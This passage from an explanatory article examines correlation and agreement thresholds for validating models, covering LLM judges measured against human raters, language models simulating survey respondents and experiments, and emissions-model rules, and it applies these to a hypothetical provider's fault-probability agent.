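The human scores in this case were quite reliable, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79 across the three raters. If we treat alpha as a reliability, as in the section on human raters, the average of the three ratings has a reliability of 0.92, and a flawless judge could expect a correlation of 0.96 with that average. A fourth person, as reliable as the other three, could expect about 0.85. The threshold of 0.80 is therefore slightly below the level of another human rater, which 13 of the models reached.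 The highest correlation was 0.88.

Judges that passed the correlation test then faced a test of agreement, because a judge can correlate perfectly with people while always scoring too harshly. This test uses Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of cases in which two raters agree and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 90% of answers and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.8. The researchers averaged the judge's kappa with each of the three people and compared it with the kappas between the people themselves:

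$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{judge}} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the human kappas and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. The researchers call a judge human-like if $z$ is between −1 and 1, which 23 judges achieved. They call four judges with $z$ above 1 "super-consistent" and accept them as well. The other nine of the 36 agreed with people too little and failed.

### The weakness of the agreement test

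Three people form only three pairs, so $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of three numbers. If the human kappas are 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, their standard deviation is 0.008, and a judge with a kappa of 0.785 gets a $z$ of −1.8 and fails. If the human kappas are 0.77, 0.80 and 0.83, the same judge gets −0.6 and passes, although the average agreement between people is the same. The three kappas aren't independent, because each person belongs to two of the pairs, but even with three independent values, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to almost 8 times the estimate.

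The published values of $z$ also don't follow from the published formula. With the same three people throughout, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ would be the same for every judge, so a higher kappa would always give a higher $z$. But Llama 3.1 8B has a kappa of 0.730 and a $z$ of −2.73, while GPT-4o has a slightly lower kappa of 0.728 and a much higher $z$ of −1.55. The researchers write that the human baseline changes with the model in the group, but the formula includes only human pairs, whose agreement doesn't depend on the model.

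A single correlation threshold of 0.825 would have selected the same judges as the agreement test. All 27 judges that passed the test had a correlation of at least 0.826, and all nine that failed had 0.823 or less. Han and colleagues explain why correlation isn't enough by describing a hypothetical judge with a correlation of 0.95 and a kappa of only 0.45. The agreement test would be valuable if such a judge appeared. The three-level scale and the reference answer for every question may have left little room for a judge to be consistently too harsh.

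The researchers are unsure whether the super-consistent judges are more reliable than people or ignore subtleties that people notice. The kappas suggest that the four judges simply agreed with people about as well as another person would. If human kappas of 0.80 reflected only random slips, a flawless judge would have a kappa of roughly $\sqrt{0.80} = 0.89$ with each person, because only one side of each comparison would contain slips. The highest kappa in the benchmark was 0.813. The "super-consistent" label depends on the tiny value of $\sigma$.

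A judge can also pass by sharing the annotators' mistakes, or fail by not sharing them, since both tests use the same three people. The chat version of GPT-5 had a correlation of only 0.809 and failed the agreement test, while the older Llama 3 70B reached 0.88. We can't tell from these figures whether GPT-5 judged badly or applied the reference answers more strictly than the annotators did.

An overall pass also doesn't guarantee good judgement on each kind of question, because the researchers pooled all six datasets for the tests. Some answers came from models that had seen no supporting documents, and others from models that had been given the right ones. This mixture probably contains many plainly wrong and plainly right answers, which would raise the correlation. A provider whose agent gives mostly good answers would need to know whether a judge can find the few bad ones.

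### Language models that answer surveys

Some companies and researchers ask a language model to answer surveys in place of people. They usually describe a person by traits such as age, sex and education, then ask how that person would reply. Researchers and companies have not agreed on a correlation threshold for this use, and even a close match with human results can hide problems.

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models with people's answers to two large surveys. They used ten questions from the US General Social Survey, on subjects such as trust, abortion and confidence in banks, and 16 questions from the World Values Survey, with respondents in 63 countries. They tested the models on about 100 respondents per question. The models gave either a single answer or a probability for every possible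 answer.

The researchers also built simple alternatives that use no language model. The main one is a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with similar characteristics. They built it from half of the respondents and tested it on people from the other half.

On the US survey, the lookup table predicted 59% of individual answers correctly. The best language model did equally well, and a logistic regression on the same characteristics did better, at 62%. On the values survey, the lookup table got 39% right and the best language model got 28%. The models also did worse on that survey when near misses earned credit, so counting only exact answers doesn't explain the gap.

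The models were much better at predicting how a whole population would answer. When they gave probabilities, the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the real distribution of US answers was 0.011 to 0.023, where 0 is a perfect match. This result alone could make the simulation look successful.

But the models greatly exaggerated the differences between groups. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. When asked whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real respondents with different levels of education differed by less than 5 percentage points, while simulated respondents differed by 74. A company that used Claude Sonnet 4.6's single answers to find the group with the most extreme opinion would have picked the wrong group in half of the US comparisons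 and 72% of the international ones.

Chen and colleagues didn't use a correlation threshold, but one could miss this exaggeration. Suppose support for a policy in five groups is really 45%, 48%, 50%, 52% and 55%, and the model predicts 10%, 34%, 50%, 66% and 90%. The average is right and the correlation is 1.0, but the model has turned a difference of 10 points into one of 80. A threshold on $r$ would catch this only if the model also got the order of the groups wrong.

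These results apply to models that received a short list of personal characteristics, and more information may help. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that gave models long interviews with 1,000 people. The models predicted those people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Using a larger model doesn't seem to be enough on its own. When Chen and colleagues asked for probabilities, Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated group differences more than the smaller Haiku 4.5 did.

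### What past correlations say about a new question

Researchers sometimes want to simulate an experiment that nobody has run on people. The usual argument for trusting the result is that the model has reproduced earlier experiments. Hullman and colleagues examine this argument and discuss two large comparisons, one of 156 experiments in psychology and management and one of 70 survey experiments. The correlation between simulated and human effect sizes was roughly 0.85 in one comparison and 0.5 in the other. In both, the models overestimated the effects on average.

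Even a correlation of 0.85 leaves a lot of uncertainty about a single new experiment. Suppose the human effects in past experiments had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the new experiment resembles them. After the best straight-line correction, the remaining error has a standard deviation of $3\sqrt{1-0.85^2} = 1.6$ points. If the corrected prediction is an effect of 4 points, the 95% range is about 1 to 7. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about −1 to 9, which includes zero. Part of this error is noise in the human results, so the models' predictions may be somewhat closer to the true effects than these ranges suggest.

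Counting successful replications can be even more misleading. In the 156 experiments, the models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But, depending on the model, they also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human study found none. If one model had both rates, a significant simulated effect would be almost no evidence that people would show it. Some of the effects missing from the human studies may be real but too small for those studies to detect. The models' answers also tend to vary less than people's, which makes small differences more likely to be significant.

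The new experiment may also differ from the old ones. If the model saw the old experiments in training, it may have reproduced their results from memory, which won't help with a question it has never seen. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies in which only one had tested models on new scenarios. The subject of the experiment can also matter. In the collection of 156 experiments, the share of main effects that the models reproduced fell from 77% to 42% for socially sensitive topics such as race and gender.

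Ruling out memorisation still wouldn't be enough, because small errors can ruin a conclusion if they differ between the groups being compared. Suppose supporters of two parties both donate $50 on average, but the model predicts $53 for one party and $47 for the other. With equal numbers of each, its average error is zero, yet it reports a $6 difference that doesn't exist. If $Z$ marks a person's party and $\varepsilon$ is the model's error, the error in the estimated difference is

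$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Z,\varepsilon)}{\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

and a high correlation between predicted and real donations doesn't make this zero. In one simulation that Hullman and colleagues cite, labels that were 90% accurate produced estimates with a bias of about 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the truth only about 40% of the time.

One way to get a justified answer is to define the full set of scenarios of interest, such as every combination of the number of players and the sum of money in an economic game. Researchers then run a random sample of these scenarios with people and measure how well the model predicts the results. Their finding applies to the whole set, but not to other games. It holds even if the model has memorised some scenarios, because the random sample includes those in roughly the same proportion as the full set.

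The other way is to collect some human answers to the new question and use them to correct the simulated ones, as in prediction-powered inference. Hullman and colleagues still consider uncorrected simulations useful for exploration, such as finding confusing instructions or deciding which of many experiments to run first. A wrong simulation then wastes some effort or leads researchers to miss a good idea, but they don't report it as a finding about people.

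### Comparing the three cases

| | Emissions models | Automated judges | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the threshold | No reason in the 2009 notice | A verbal label from a medical guide | No agreed threshold |
| Other requirements | Accuracy, bias and variance tests, then regular audits | Agreement with three people | None in common |
| Errors that can pass | Changes that occur at constant load | Mistakes shared with the raters | Exaggerated group differences |

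The emissions rule is the strongest of these, mainly because it limits the error in real units and requires testing over the model's whole working range, with continued testing after approval. Its correlation threshold of 0.8 matters less, since removing it would change little for plants with widely varying emissions. Without the accuracy limit, models that are off by half could pass.

But the provider can't simply copy either set of tests for its probabilities. A is perfectly calibrated, yet it fails the 10% limit. Its average error over the 200 tested lines is zero, but the differences between probabilities and outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.447, so the margin for chance is about 0.06, or 12.5% of the observed fault rate of 0.5. A would need about 307 tested lines to pass, even if its average error stayed at exactly zero. The limit suits chimney measurements because each run gives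 a fairly precise number, whereas each tested line gives only a yes or no.

The agreement test does worse. Suppose the provider counts every probability above 0.5 as a verdict of "faulty". A's verdicts then match the technicians' on 70% of lines, which gives a kappa of 0.4, and B's match on 60%, which gives 0.2. If the provider halves B's probabilities, as it should, none is above 0.5, so every line counts as sound. B's kappa then falls to zero, although its Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.175.

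If the provider does want a correlation threshold for an output such as signal loss, it can derive one from the error it can tolerate. With a typical tolerable error of $e$ after the best straight-line correction, and true values with a standard deviation of $s$, the correlation must be at least

$$r = \sqrt{1-\frac{e^2}{s^2}}$$

Suppose an error of 3 decibels is acceptable. In the region with varied cables, where the true losses have a standard deviation of 10 decibels, the agent needs a correlation of 0.95. In the region with similar cables, where the standard deviation is 4 decibels, it needs only 0.66. A threshold of 0.8 would be too low for the first region and too high for the second.
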